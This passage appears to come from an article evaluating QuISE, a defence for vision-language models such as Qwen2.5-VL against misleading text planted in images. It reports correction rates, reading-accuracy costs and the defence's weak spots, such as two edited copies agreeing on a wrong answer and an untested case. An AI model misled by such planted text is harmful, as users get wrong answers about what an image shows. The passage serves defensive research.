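SELF makes up more than half of all the pictures, so the last column mostly reflects results on SELF. QuISE corrected between 68% and 75% of the answers that the misleading text had turned from right to wrong, and introduced errors in at most about 1% of the answers that were right despite the text. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects.

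Reading ability drops more. On two sets of questions that require reading, with no misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original performance. Comparing two copies is essential, because with a single edited copy the model kept only 40%. Requiring three copies to agree raised the figure to 83% but corrected slightly fewer misled answers.

The agreement rule can fail when the two copies lead to the same wrong answer. If the question is "Does the sign say stop?", a model would answer "no" for both copies, and QuISE would replace a correct "yes" with "no". Questions with few possible answers should be the most prone to this error.

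Lu and colleagues did not test RIO-Bench's fourth case, a reading question with misleading text nearby. In that case, QuISE might edit both the real sign and the false one, get two different answers and fall back on its first answer, which may already be wrong. QuISE also needs at least three answers from the model for every picture it edits, plus the steps that find and replace the text. That is acceptable for checking an uploaded photograph, but probably too slow for a car.
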